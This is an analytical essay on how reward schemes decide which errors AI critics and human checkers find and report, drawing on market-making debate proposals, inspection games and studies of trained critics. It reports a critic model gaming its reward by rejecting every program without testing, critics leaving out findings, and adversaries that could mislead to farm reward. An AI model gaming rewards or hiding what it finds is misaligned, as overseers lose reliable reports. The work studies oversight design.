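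This makes the quadratic rule more attractive than the table suggests. It pays the same dollar for a ten-point movement from any starting belief. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* proves that, when the sponsor doesn't know the forecaster's starting belief, no rule's worst-case incentive is more than 32 times as strong as the quadratic rule's. The bet gives a stronger incentive when the sponsor already knows what the forecaster believes and wants her to check it.

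### When the terms change over time

A scoring rule offers a forecaster the same terms however long she has worked. Li and Libgober ask whether a sponsor could get her to work more by offering terms that depend on when she reports. Their forecaster is like an analyst searching a company's accounts for a telling sign. In each round she can make an effort to look. If she finds nothing, she decides whether to continue, and once she finds a sign there is nothing more to learn. The sponsor sees neither her effort nor what she finds.

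In one example, the analyst can do up to ten rounds of work and initially gives the company a two-thirds chance of succeeding. If it will succeed, each round turns up an encouraging sign with probability 1/3 and a discouraging one with probability 1/10. If it will fail, these probabilities are 1/10 and 1/5. A round is more likely to turn up a sign of some kind if the company will succeed, so she gradually becomes more pessimistic if she finds nothing.

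With a maximum reward of $100, the best fixed scoring rule can keep the analyst searching for all ten rounds without a sign only if each round costs her less than about $4.10. Terms that change over time raise that limit to about $4.90. As she grows pessimistic, she is tempted to stop looking, predict failure and collect the reward for that prediction. The sponsor can counter this by making the reward generous at first and reducing it later. He can't do this under a fixed rule, because an analyst who reported in round ten could still choose the terms meant for round one. Raising rewards over time wouldn't work either, because she could hide an early discovery or do nothing and claim the higher reward later.

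The advantage disappears in several simpler settings. Li and Libgober prove that a fixed rule does as well when there are only two rounds, when finding nothing is uninformative, when any sign settles the question, or when only one kind of sign can appear. Their result doesn't apply directly to the coin, where every flip adds a little information and no flip ends the search. But it shows that even the best fixed scoring rule can leave a forecaster less informed than she could have been for the same maximum reward.

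### Do people behave as if small losses don't matter?

Psychologists encountered flat payoffs long before anyone wrote down the coin model. In the mid-1950s, they began paying participants in perception experiments for correct answers, hoping that self-interest would lead them to report what they had actually perceived. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973), in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, call this "validation by cupidity" and consider it the best method available. They also warn that payoffs are weak instructions, because a participant can see from them what she should do but loses little by doing something else.

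In one example, a participant decides which of two objects is brighter, earning one cent if she is right and nothing if she is wrong. She should name the first object whenever she thinks it is more likely to be the brighter one. If she instead names it only when she is at least 75 percent sure, and every degree of confidence is equally common, she still earns about 92 percent of what she could have earned. When even the best strategy is right only 60 percent of the time, someone who ignores the objects and guesses at random earns five-sixths as much as someone who follows that strategy.

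Multiplying the payments by a hundred would make her mistakes cost a hundred times as many cents, but the same percentage of her earnings. The coin model assumes she compares the cents with the effort of doing better, so larger stakes should make her more careful. If she thinks in percentages instead, which von Winterfeldt and Edwards allow is possible, raising the stakes would make no difference.

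Economists had a similar argument over auctions. In a first-price auction, each person submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays her bid. Suppose four people each know how much the item is worth to them, and each value is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to $10. In theory, if they care only about average profit, each should bid three-quarters of her value, so someone who values the item at $8 should bid $6. Participants in experiments consistently bid more than this.

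Harrison (1989), in *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, objects that researchers had measured deviations from the theory in bids, when expected earnings would be a more natural measure. In the example, bidding $6.50 instead of $6 lowers the bidder's expected profit from $1.02 to $0.98. Harrison concludes that the losses in the published experiments were too small to justify rejecting the theory.

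Cox, Smith and Walker (1992), in their comment on *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, reply that they had already tested this explanation by raising the payoffs. If people overbid because it cost them little, they should have overbid less when it cost them more. Tripling the payoffs had no significant effect on bids. In later experiments that multiplied payoffs by as much as twenty, bids moved slightly further from the theory, but again the change was not significant. They also argue that Harrison made the losses look smaller than they were by reporting medians. A median bid rarely wins, so changing it has little effect on expected profit. In one series of experiments, participants made about $22 per experiment, while the recommended bids would have earned them about $48.

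Flat payoffs explain overbidding poorly, because they make the loss small whether a bid is too high or too low. In the example, a bid of $5.50 sacrifices slightly less expected profit than a bid of $6.50, so careless bidders should err on the low side at least as often. Cox and colleagues suggest that people bid high because they dislike the risk of losing the auction. Their experiments are less informative about the effort of gathering information, since the bidders already knew what the item was worth to them and only had to work out a bid.

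Larger payoff differences seem to reduce scatter. Cox and colleagues describe bargaining experiments, published by Siegel and Fouraker in 1960, in which the researchers increased the difference in payoff between the outcome that theory predicted and the outcomes next to it. The results supported the theory both before and after the increase, but varied much less when the difference was larger. A correction threshold would produce this pattern, because fewer errors are small enough to ignore when mistakes cost more.

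Cox and colleagues add that standard theory does not predict such an effect, because a person who wants only money should choose the option that pays the most, even if others pay almost as much. If the size of the loss affects her choice, she must care about something besides the payment. In the coin model, that is the effort of another flip.

The false reports in the study by Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson also look more like overbidding than like random scatter. People reported more truthfully when the numerical details of the incentives were hidden, which should not have happened if they had misreported only because accuracy wasn't worth the trouble. A sponsor who raised the stake to reduce these errors could spend sixteen times as much without halving them.

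## What goes uncorrected when AI systems are rewarded for correcting one another?

A scoring rule needs an outcome to score a forecast against. When someone asks an AI system whether a proof is valid or a bridge is safe, there may be no such outcome, and she may be unable to check the answer herself. Several proposals address this by rewarding a second AI system for changing her mind about the first system's answer. The reward then depends on what she finally believes, and an error goes uncorrected if no system would gain enough reward by pointing it out.

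### Paying for a change of mind

In *How to buy a truth from a liar*, Grace considers a client who wants to hire an expert she doesn't trust. The client can verify each piece of evidence he shows her, but he chooses which pieces to show. Grace suggests paying him every time the client changes her mind within a set period. If he stopped while he still had evidence that would change her mind again, he would give up a payment, so his most profitable strategy leaves her with the right conclusion.

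Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, applies this idea to training AI. One model, the predictor, estimates the probability that a person will answer yes to a question after hearing the arguments. A second model, the adversary, writes an argument meant to move that estimate as far as possible. The predictor then revises its estimate, and the two models repeat these steps until the estimate stops changing. The person reads all the arguments and gives her own probability. The predictor's reward depends on how close its estimates were to her probability, and the adversary's reward depends on how far each argument moved the predictor's estimate. After training, Hubinger would keep the predictor and discard the adversary.

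The adversary's reward comes from an analogy with a trader who can influence the event she is betting on. Suppose a contract costs p and her budget B is too small to move the price. If she can raise the event's probability to r, she first buys B/p contracts and expects to gain B(r − p)/p. If she can lower it to r, she first buys No contracts instead and expects to gain B(p − r)/(1 − p). With $50 and a price of 50 cents, she expects to gain $1 for every percentage point by which she moves the probability, so her expected gain is proportional to the size of the change, not its square. A commenter on Hubinger's post reads the adversary's reward the same way, giving a reward of 0.5 to an argument that moves an answer by 0.5.

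This makes small errors much more rewarding to correct than under the quadratic rule. If an argument costs $1 to produce, the trader corrects any error larger than one point, while a forecaster with a $100 stake under the quadratic rule ignores errors of up to ten points. Halving the trader's threshold requires doubling her pay, compared with quadrupling it under the quadratic rule. The reward has the same V shape as the single bet described earlier, but the tip of the V moves to the predictor's latest estimate in every round, so the next correction always starts at the tip.

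The drawback is that the adversary earns as much for making the estimate worse as for making it better. If it planned ahead, it could move the estimate from 50 percent to 60, back to 50 and up to 60 again, and earn three times as much as it would by stopping at 60. Hubinger recalls that Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, had rejected Grace's scheme because an expert who planned ahead would split his information into tiny pieces. Hubinger responds by requiring a myopic adversary, which considers only its reward for the current round and therefore presents everything that pushes the estimate in one direction in a single round.

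Hubinger doesn't penalize the adversary for making arguments, so in principle the adversary should correct errors of any size. If the designers penalized long arguments or heavy computation, it would leave errors below some size uncorrected. Even without such a penalty, training might teach the adversary little about one-point errors if its reward varied by more than one point between attempts.

### When nothing is left to earn

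If the predictor gives the right answer straight away, the adversary gets no reward. This resembles Grossman and Stiglitz's paradox, in which nobody pays to study an asset whose price already reflects all available information.

In the commenter's example, a person has to say how many of a large number of tossed coins landed heads, but she can look at only one coin at a time and counts each coin she hasn't seen as half a head. An adversary that reveals one coin per round moves her answer by half a head and is rewarded each time. If the predictor announced the true total at the start, the adversary would gain nothing by revealing coins. The commenter therefore doubts that training would settle on the truth. Hubinger replies that an adversary that considers how its own habits shape the predictor's isn't myopic in the sense he requires. He proposes ways to train for the right kind of myopia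 but says it is still unknown whether they would work.

A stable estimate can also be wrong. The estimate predicts what a person will think, and it is stable when the adversary can find no argument that would change it. Hubinger accepts that some false arguments may convince people more than any true one, even after they have heard every reply. The adversary can't earn anything by correcting such an error, however large the reward.

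Stopping too early causes a different problem. Another commenter imagines asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea. After a fixed number of rounds, that person's view might depend mostly on their prior beliefs, because centuries of argument still haven't settled the question. Hubinger intends the process to run until the estimates converge, but he doesn't know how a trained predictor would treat a question that takes longer to settle than any it saw in training.

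### Trying it with language models

*Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* describes a small version that Holmes built for a course in 2024. This version showed that openly available language models could play both parts, but it did not yet include the step in which they learn from their rewards.

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, ran the procedure on 16 models. In each trial, one copy of a model stated a claim, its reasoning and a probability. Another copy, the trader, was told to write the argument that would shift this probability most. The first copy then judged again after reading the trader's arguments. The researchers compared the accuracy of its first and last judgments on five sets of questions, which covered common misconceptions, everyday dilemmas, general knowledge, justice and basic moral intuitions. The table gives the change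 in accuracy from first to last judgment in percentage points, and the average weights the five sets equally. Model sizes are in billions of parameters (B).

| Model | Average change | Worst of five | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +0.8 | −1.2 | +2.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | +1.7 | −0.5 | +3.7 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | +5.9 | +2.5 | +7.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −1.2 | −3.0 | +1.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −0.8 | −3.3 | +0.5 |
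| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.0 | −1.5 | +1.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | +5.6 | +2.5 | +7.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | +10.5 | +6.3 | +19.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | +14.0 | +11.3 | +18.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | +8.3 | +2.8 | +20.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | +4.0 | +0.2 | +5.8 |
| Qwen3 235B | +6.5 | +0.4 | +13.0 |
| Llama 3 1B | −0.2 | −1.8 | +1.5 |
| Llama 3 3B | +2.1 | −1.6 | +9.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.4 | −3.5 | +1.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | +3.9 | −1.6 | +17.0 |

Accuracy rose in 58 of the 80 comparisons and fell in 22. Gho and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models gain most, because small ones can't follow the arguments well and large ones have fewer mistakes to fix. The Qwen models roughly fit this pattern, although the largest gained more than the next largest. Among the Llama models, however, the largest gained most.

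These gains are weak evidence for Hubinger's proposal. The experiment tested whether counterarguments improve answers, and they often did. But the trader followed a prompt and never learned from a reward, so the results don't show which errors a rewarded adversary would ignore. The gains were also measured against a first answer, so some models might have improved just as much if asked to reconsider without the trader's arguments.

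Each trial ended after ten judgments, or earlier if the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of one another. A trial in which the model's estimates went from 0.45 to 0.55 to 0.64 would have ended there, although the model had just switched from no to yes and its estimate was still rising. The trader would have lost nothing by making another argument, and stopped because the procedure ended. The researchers chose the 0.2 tolerance, so it doesn't measure how large an error the incentives would leave uncorrected.

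### A true claim that costs too much to defend

Rewarding a model for immediately changing someone's mind can also discourage it from sharing all the relevant facts. In an example from *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026), a person thinks an event has a 10 percent chance. One fact would raise her estimate to 40 percent, and a second would then lower it to 20 percent. Under the logarithmic rule, she would value the first fact alone at about 0.31 per unit of stake, but the two together at only 0.04. A model rewarded according to her valuation will therefore withhold the second fact.

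To remedy this, Sudhir and Tran-Thanh let further copies of the model add information and calculate each copy's reward at the end. After each addition, the overseer notes what the person would now do. When the additions stop, she estimates how much better or worse each change of plan made her decision, given everything she has heard. Each copy earns the value of the change it caused, minus the price of its information. If a later copy overturns a claim, the copy that made the claim earns less. The process stops when the next copy's expected reward is lower for adding information than for staying silent. The number of copies is unlimited because a fixed group could agree on a misleading story and share the rewards.

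They describe this as a generalization of market making, but it rewards small corrections differently. If the person has to state a probability, scored by the quadratic rule, the reward again grows with the square of the error. If she has to choose between two actions, a correction earns nothing unless it changes her choice.

The theory predicts that only one copy will speak. Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show that, in equilibrium, the first copy offers information that no later copy can profitably answer. If several pieces qualify, it offers the one that looks most valuable on its own. The other copies' silence therefore doesn't show that the person has heard what she most needed to know.

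In the main example, the first copy withholds a true claim. Suppose a town is deciding whether to close a bridge, and the right decision is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. The town should close the bridge, but would keep it open without further information. The first copy can report a crack at little cost, and another copy can reply, also at little cost, that the sensor was faulty. Only a full X-ray, which costs 100, would show that the crack is real. The table gives each copy's reward, ignoring the small cost of the first two reports.

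| What the town hears | Its decision | Report of the crack earns | Sensor reply earns | X-ray earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Keep open | – | – | – |
| Crack | Close | 1 | – | – |
| Crack, sensor | Keep open | −1 | 1 | – |
| Crack, sensor, X-ray | Close | 1 | −1 | −99 |

No copy will spend 100 on an X-ray to earn 1. The sensor reply is therefore safe to make, and anyone who reports the crack will lose 1. So nobody reports it, and the bridge stays open. An unanswered report of the crack would have been enough for the town to decide correctly without the X-ray.

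If the decision were worth 1,000 instead of 1, a copy that paid 100 for the X-ray would earn a net 900. Anyone tempted to blame the sensor would expect a copy to do this and prove them wrong, so nobody would blame it. The report of the crack would stand without an X-ray. In this example, a true claim goes unsaid only when the decision is worth less than the 100 it costs to defend the claim.

Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope that something similar holds in general, so that the person's loss never exceeds some measure of the cost of defending the right information. They have not proved this or settled what the measure should be. In a longer argument, each defence may need its own defence, so it isn't obvious which costs to count. Even if they prove such a bound, it will allow large losses wherever the truth is expensive to establish. If defending a claim required a $1 million experiment, the person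 could lose up to $1 million.

### The error rate at which checking stops

The copies in that example know what is wrong and have to decide whether to say so. A checker usually has to look before she knows whether there is an error at all. Suppose she earns R for each error she finds. Checking one item costs her c and reveals an error with probability d if there is one. If a fraction e of the items contain errors, checking an item earns her e × d × R on average, so it pays only when

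e > c/(R × d)

With c = $5, R = $500 and d = 0.8, this floor is 1.25 percent. At that rate she finds an average of one error per hundred items, and the $500 she earns covers the cost of checking all hundred. If errors are rarer than that, she loses money by checking.

Improving the system that produces the items can increase the errors in the finished work. Suppose 3 percent of the items contain errors. A reviewer checks them all and misses a fifth of the errors, so 0.6 percent of the finished items are wrong. If the system improves until only 1.2 percent of its items are wrong, the reviewer stops checking and all 1.2 percent get through.

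The smallest error worth correcting depends on how the reward changes with the size of the error. Suppose correcting a ten-point error in a probability earns $500. The next table compares a reward proportional to the error, as in Hubinger's analogy, with one proportional to its square, as under the quadratic rule.

| Size of each error | Floor if reward is proportional to size | Floor if reward is proportional to its square |
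|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1.25% | 1.25% |
| 5 points | 2.5% | 5% |
| 2 points | 6.25% | 31% |
| 1 point | 12.5% | never worth checking |

Under the squared reward, a checker would not check even if she knew that every item was one point off. She would earn $5 for each error she found but would find only four in five, so she would average $4 per item, which is less than checking costs her.

Whether the floor is too high depends on how much harm an error does. If each error costs the user $10,000, checking is worthwhile down to an error rate of 0.06 percent, but a checker who earns $500 for each error she finds stops at 1.25 percent. Paying her $10,000 would close this gap if the overseer can afford it and nobody can collect the money by creating errors. For an AI critic, R is the training reward for a correct flag, and c is the training penalty for extra computation or length. If c is zero,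 the floor is zero, though a penalty for false flags can still make a critic less likely to report what it finds.

Adding a second checker can raise the error rate needed to make checking worthwhile. If two people check the same item independently and split the reward when both find the error, each expects $240 per error instead of $400. The second person then checks only if more than 2.1 percent of the items are wrong.

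### Inspection games and the verifier's dilemma

So far the error rate has been fixed, but whoever does the work may be more or less careful depending on how often it is checked. Game theorists call this an inspection game and first studied it in arms control. A country that expects no inspections is tempted to cheat, but inspecting a country that never cheats wastes money.

Suppose a worker saves $2 per item by skipping a step, which always causes an error, and loses $50 if the checker catches it. If the worker never skipped the step, the checker would stop checking, and the worker would then start skipping it. The only stable outcome is for both to act unpredictably. The worker skips the step on 1.25 percent of items, just often enough for checking to break even. The checker checks 5 percent of items, just often enough for skipping to break even. She finds 80 percent of the errors in the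 items she checks, so the worker's average loss from skipping is 0.05 × 0.8 × $50 = $2, the same amount skipping saves. Overall, she catches only 4 percent of the errors.

Doubling the worker's penalty halves the amount of checking needed to deter him, so the checker looks at only 2.5 percent of items. The error rate stays the same, with the worker still skipping the step on 1.25 percent of items. Doubling the checker's reward halves the error rate, because it makes checking profitable when errors are rarer.

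The overseer can do better by committing to check a random 6 percent of items, whether or not the checks pay for themselves. Skipping the step would then save the worker $2 but cost him an average of $2.40, so he would stop skipping it. The checks would cost an average of 30 cents per item and find no skipped steps. This works only for errors that the worker chooses to make. A model that makes mistakes unintentionally will keep making them at the same rate, at least until it learns from the corrections.

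In blockchains, this problem is called the verifier's dilemma. On Ethereum before 2022, miners used computers to compete to add the next block of transactions, and earned a reward for each block they added. They were also supposed to check the transactions in other miners' blocks, but checking earned nothing and took time from work on their own. A miner who skipped the check gained a head start, and lost out only if she built on an invalid block that the others rejected. If the head start was worth c and that loss was L, checking was worthwhile only when more than a fraction c/L of blocks were invalid. A miner had less reason to check when the others checked more reliably.

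Some newer systems accept a result unless somebody challenges it, and pay successful challengers. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade et al., 2026) proposes a similar system for questions that have no public outcome, such as which of two language models is better at a task. Traders submit evidence as well as bets, and the evidence can settle the market. An AI model verifies each submission by default, but a trader can put down a stake to dispute its ruling. If the model is seldom wrong, traders have little reason to check its rulings closely, so its few mistakes may go unchallenged.

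Hossain and colleagues assume that traders already have their evidence, so their analysis leaves out the effort of looking for it. That effort would matter more as the market went on, because they use Hanson's scoring rule with a stake, b, that shrinks as good evidence accumulates. Cutting b to a quarter of its value doubles the smallest error worth correcting.

### Planting errors to keep checkers looking

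An overseer can keep checking worthwhile by adding errors of his own. If he plants errors in a fraction f of the items and pays the same reward for finding them, a checker who can't tell them from real ones keeps checking as long as

(e + f) × d × R > c

If only 0.25 percent of the items contain real errors, a reward of $500 per error is too small to make checking worthwhile. If the overseer plants errors in just over another 1 percent of the items, checking pays again, and the checker finds 80 percent of each kind of error, real and planted. The overseer keeps a record of the errors he planted and removes any that she misses.

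| | No planted errors | Errors planted in 1% of items |
|---|---|---|
| Items the checker examines | none | all |
| Rewards paid per item | $0 | $5 |
| Real errors that get through | 0.25% | 0.05% |

Planting errors doesn't make checking any cheaper. The overseer pays about $5 per item in rewards, which is what the checking costs, and $4 of that goes on errors he planted himself. He removes one real error for every 500 items, so the arrangement is worthwhile only if each real error would have cost him more than $2,500. Raising the reward to $2,500 without planting anything would cost the same, but he would have to keep raising it as the work improved, to $62,500 if one item in 10,000 were wrong. And if the checker believed that no real errors were left, no reward would get her to check unless he planted errors for her to find.

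A high reward also tempts the worker to make an error deliberately and split the money with the checker. The overseer can avoid this by paying the larger sum only for planted errors, which the worker doesn't know about. With the larger prize, the overseer can plant far fewer errors. One planted error in 10,000 items, with a prize of $62,500, gives the checker the same average income as one in 80 with a prize of $500, though she may wait a long time for it. The design of Truebit, a system for outsourcing computation from a blockchain, uses this idea. It occasionally forces whoever does the computation to submit a wrong answer, and pays a jackpot to verifiers who catch it.

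The bugs that contractors inserted into code to train CriticGPT could also serve as an incentive, but only if a critic can't recognize them. A critic that learned how these bugs differ from ordinary ones could collect the reward for finding them and ignore the ordinary ones. Airport security has a milder version of this problem. Its software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of passengers' bags to keep screeners alert. If the pictures looked artificial, screeners could learn to spot them without getting any better at finding real weapons.

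Planted errors also have to be as hard to find as the errors the overseer cares about. Suppose a quick skim costs the checker $1 and finds 80 percent of blatant errors but no subtle ones, while the full $5 check finds 80 percent of both. If the overseer plants only blatant errors, the checker will just skim unless more than 1 percent of items contain subtle errors, because the full check costs her another $4 and earns her more only when it finds a subtle error. Planting more blatant errors doesn't change that threshold. To get her to look for rarer subtle errors, the overseer has to plant some, which requires knowing the right answer well enough to get it slightly wrong on purpose.

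## Do trained AI critics and human reviewers pass over errors that do not pay?

Planted errors give a checker a reason to look for errors, but they do little to make her report what she finds and nothing to stop others from ignoring her report. Studies of AI critics and human reviewers show all three failures (not looking, not reporting and ignoring reports), and each needs a different remedy. A reviewer may also miss an error because she lacks the skill to see it, so a miss alone is not evidence of a poor incentive.

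### Guessing instead of checking

*Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of a critic that stopped looking for errors. It describes Arbiter, a model trained to judge programs written for programming contests. Arbiter reads the problem and a candidate program, can write and run its own tests, and then accepts or rejects the program. If it rejects the program, it also describes the fault and supplies an input meant to make the program fail. It never sees the contest's official tests.

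In a trial run, the reward depended only on whether the verdict was right. Since 85 percent of the training programs were faulty, a model could be right 85 percent of the time by rejecting everything. The average number of tool calls per attempt fell from 4.9 to below one, and the share of attempts that used no tools rose from 45 percent to over 70 percent. The training reward kept rising, but accuracy on a separate set of programs stayed between 56 and 58 percent.

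A checker facing the error-rate floor stops looking because errors are too rare, but here errors were so common that the critic could score well by rejecting every program without testing it. Testing could raise the reward by at most 15 points, and could lower it if the critic was a weak judge. Before training, the same model with the same tools gave the right verdict 71 percent of the time on a benchmark where a third of the programs were correct. If it was about equally accurate on good and faulty programs, it would have earned less by trusting its own tests than by rejecting everything, and would have had to become a much better judge before testing raised its reward.

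### Paying for a working counterexample

Deng and colleagues then made most of the reward for a rejection depend on the evidence behind it. Arbiter can earn the following amounts on a faulty program.

| Step | Reward added |
|---|---|
| Rejects the program | 0.05 |
| Supplies code that runs and prints an input | 0.05 |
| The input is legal under the problem's rules | 0.10 |
| The input makes the program fail | 0.75 |
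| Names the right type of failure | 0.05 |

Accepting a correct program earns 1. On the training set, rejecting everything without evidence now earns about 0.04 on average, and accepting everything earns 0.15. A critic can earn much more only by breaking faulty programs.

After training with this reward, Arbiter found a working counterexample for 62.7 percent of faulty programs across two benchmarks, up from 40.6 percent. Its verdict score on the benchmark that includes correct programs rose from 71.4 to 87.4 percent. It still missed about half of the subtle faults in programs that had passed the standard tests until another user found a way to break them, though its success rate on these programs rose from 31.5 to 50.7 percent.

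These figures compare Arbiter with the untrained model, so they don't measure how much of the gain came from rewarding counterexamples. The collapse in tool use under the simpler reward is better evidence that the choice of reward mattered.

A working counterexample is only a proxy for understanding the fault, but it seems to be a good one. Three competitive programmers checked 400 of Arbiter's diagnoses and judged 83 percent correct. Among the diagnoses that came with a counterexample, the counterexample worked for 71.6 percent of the correct ones and 10.3 percent of the wrong or empty ones.

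### Charging for long investigations

Over 50 steps of training, the median length of Arbiter's investigations grew from 22,600 to 29,500 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). The share of attempts that Deng and colleagues had to abandon, nearly always because time ran out, rose from 13.6 to 26.6 percent. They therefore tried penalizing successful attempts that were longer than most of the other best attempts at the same program. The version they adopted took 0.6 off a reward of about 1.

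Applying the penalty at every step helped at first. The median response fell from 25,900 to 17,200 tokens, and successful counterexamples peaked at 62.3 percent. But responses then shrank further, to 12,900 tokens. The median number of turns (in which the model runs something and reads the result) fell from 10 to 7, and successful counterexamples fell to 59.1 percent. By then almost no attempts were timing out, so the penalty was mainly discouraging useful work. Deng and colleagues chose instead to switch it on and off.

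A drop of three points in one training run is modest evidence, but it is the effect we would expect when looking costs more.

Commercial models also miss errors that they could find with more effort. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested ten models on 1,000 past pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase), each containing a bug that a person had later confirmed. The best model, Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9 percent of the bugs in its first five comments, although it ran code in only 9.7 percent of its turns. Increasing a smaller model's reasoning effort raised the share it caught from 36 to 57 percent, at 23 times the cost.

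OpenAI reports a related effect in its own code reviewer. When the reviewer has less computation, its performance drops faster on model-written code than on human-written code.

### People who look briefly

Paid human reviewers also search less than they could. Contractors caught far fewer inserted bugs than CriticGPT did, and McAleese and colleagues judged from reading the reviews that the main reason was their shortness, followed by gaps in the contractors' knowledge and then the difficulty of the bugs. The contractors made fewer comments when they worked without a model's help, even though they typically spent fifty minutes on an answer. The researchers didn't vary the contractors' pay, so their ranking doesn't establish whether higher pay would have led to longer reviews.

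CriticGPT also reviewed a large number of answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated flawless. Wherever it reported a problem, a person rechecked the answer using the critique. In 24 percent of these cases, the person agreed that the answer had a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor reviewed answers rated flawless without a critique, only 6 percent got a similarly poor rating.

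The gap suggests that people can confirm many errors they don't find by themselves. The gap probably overstates the effect, because the 24 percent comes only from answers the critic had singled out. Some reviewers may also have accepted a persuasive but mistaken critique.

In ordinary software work, the amount of code is growing faster than the attention people give it. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of pull requests on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, rose 23 percent in 2025, while review comments rose 0.35 percent. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that 16 percent of its own pull requests used to receive substantive comments, and that 54 percent do now that an AI system reviews nearly all of them. Some of the extra comments may have been unnecessary, and Anthropic sells the reviewer, but people were probably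 missing some things worth mentioning.

In laboratory searches that resemble baggage screening, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. They may be weighing effort against reward, since a longer look at each image seldom finds anything. Or they may have answered "no" so many times in a row that they have started to do it automatically. An experiment that changed only the payment for finding a target, and kept targets equally rare, could help to separate the two explanations.

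### Errors found but not reported

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, a guide for developers, warns that if the model is told to be conservative or to report only serious problems, it may investigate thoroughly but leave out the bugs it finds that fall below the stated bar. This raises the precision of its flags and lowers its recall. Anthropic suggests asking for every finding, with a confidence level and a severity, and filtering the list afterwards.

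The standard prompt in Yang and colleagues' review software encourages models to report only important findings. When they requested a fuller list, ranked by severity, detection improved by up to 5.8 percent for 10 percent more money. Using several agents improved it by 4.7 percent at more than five times the cost. The small added cost of the fuller list suggests that the models had already found, or nearly found, many of the extra bugs. But the new prompt also encouraged them to explore, so part of the gain may have come from a more thorough search.

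In 2024, CriticGPT had an explicit setting for how readily it flagged possible errors. It wrote 28 critiques of each answer, each made up of highlighted passages with comments. A model trained to predict human ratings gave each critique a quality score. The system then added a bonus for each highlight and picked the critique with the highest total. If a doubtful comment lowers the quality score by 0.2, including it raises the total when the bonus is 0.3 and lowers it when the bonus is 0.1. McAleese and colleagues tried four bonus levels, which gave averages of two to five highlights.

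A larger bonus produced more complete critiques but also more false claims and nitpicks. Across the models McAleese and colleagues studied, those that caught more bugs also invented more. Without the bonus, CriticGPT was so cautious that it missed some problems ordinary ChatGPT reported, although the researchers think being trained with less compute also contributed.

CriticGPT also learned not to report many types of error that were rare among the bugs contractors had inserted for its training. Reporting such errors had seldom been rewarded, so the omission fits the incentive explanation well. It doesn't show whether the critic detected these errors without reporting them or had stopped looking for them.

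McAleese and colleagues trained separate models only to tell whether a contractor had tampered with a program, so they could estimate how many bugs critics detect but don't report. If these models had found bugs that the critics never mentioned, the critics might have detected those bugs without reporting them. But in the tenth of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54 percent of the time. Because this model missed so many bugs that critics caught, it is a poor measure of what critics leave out.

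### When suspicion without proof earns little

Rewarding proof also makes an unproved suspicion less worth reporting. If Arbiter can't find an input that breaks a program, rejecting the program earns about 0.20 if it is faulty, while accepting it earns 1 if it is correct. If a wrong rejection earns nothing, a judge that maximizes its expected reward should accept any program with more than a one-in-six chance of being correct, including one that it rated 80 percent likely to be faulty.

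Deng and colleagues tested a penalty, λ, which they subtracted from the reward whenever Arbiter accepted a faulty program. With λ at 0.5, the judge should accept a program only if its chance of being correct exceeds 41 percent. In the training set, 15 programs in 100 are correct. If the judge breaks 60 percent of the 85 faulty ones, 34 of them survive along with the 15 correct ones, so a surviving program has a 31 percent chance of being correct. If the judge has no other evidence, it should accept all the survivors when there is no penalty and reject them all when λ is 0.5.

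Arbiter's verdicts changed much less than that, presumably because it has other evidence, such as its own reading of the code. The table gives results for 630 harder programs, 210 of them correct. The counts follow from the percentages Deng and colleagues report.

| | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs accepted | 207 | 163 |
| Faulty programs among them | 46 | 31 |
| Correct programs rejected | 49 | 78 |
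| Share of accepted programs that are correct | 77.78% | 80.98% |
| Share of correct programs accepted | 76.67% | 62.86% |
| Flag precision (share of rejections that are right) | 88.4% | 83.3% |
| Recall (share of faulty programs rejected) | 89.0% | 92.6% |

The penalty kept out 15 faulty programs, but also 29 correct ones. On 270 easier programs, it kept out two faulty ones and five correct ones. It was worthwhile only for a user who loses about twice as much by accepting a faulty program as by rejecting a correct one. Deng and colleagues set λ to zero in the final version, but don't consider either setting best for every purpose.

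Arbiter often reported suspected faults that it couldn't prove, even though there was no penalty for leaving them out. The final version rejected 83 percent of the faulty programs that had passed standard tests, although it could break only 51 percent. The reward formula therefore predicts the direction of its behaviour better than the amount.

### Do critics learn to overlook minor errors?

Few training methods grade errors by severity. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes one that does. Mathematicians graded proofs as complete (1), sound but with minor errors or gaps (0.5), or fatally flawed (0). A model called the verifier had to list each proof's problems and predict its grade. Its reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its grade and the mathematicians' grade.

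| Verifier's grade | Proof is complete | Proof has a minor flaw | Proof has a fatal flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Minor flaw | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fatal flaw | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The verifier loses half as much reward for overlooking a minor flaw as for overlooking a fatal one, so its incentive to look for minor flaws is weaker. If a proof is equally likely to be complete or to have a minor flaw, finding out which raises the verifier's expected reward by 0.25, compared with 0.5 if the possible flaw is fatal.

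Once the verifier has checked for flaws, it needs the same level of confidence to report a minor flaw as a fatal one. The penalty for a false alarm is also half as large for a minor flaw, so in both cases the verifier should report the flaw if it is more likely than not to be real. To get the verifier to report fatal flaws on weaker evidence, a designer would have to penalize missing one more than falsely reporting one.

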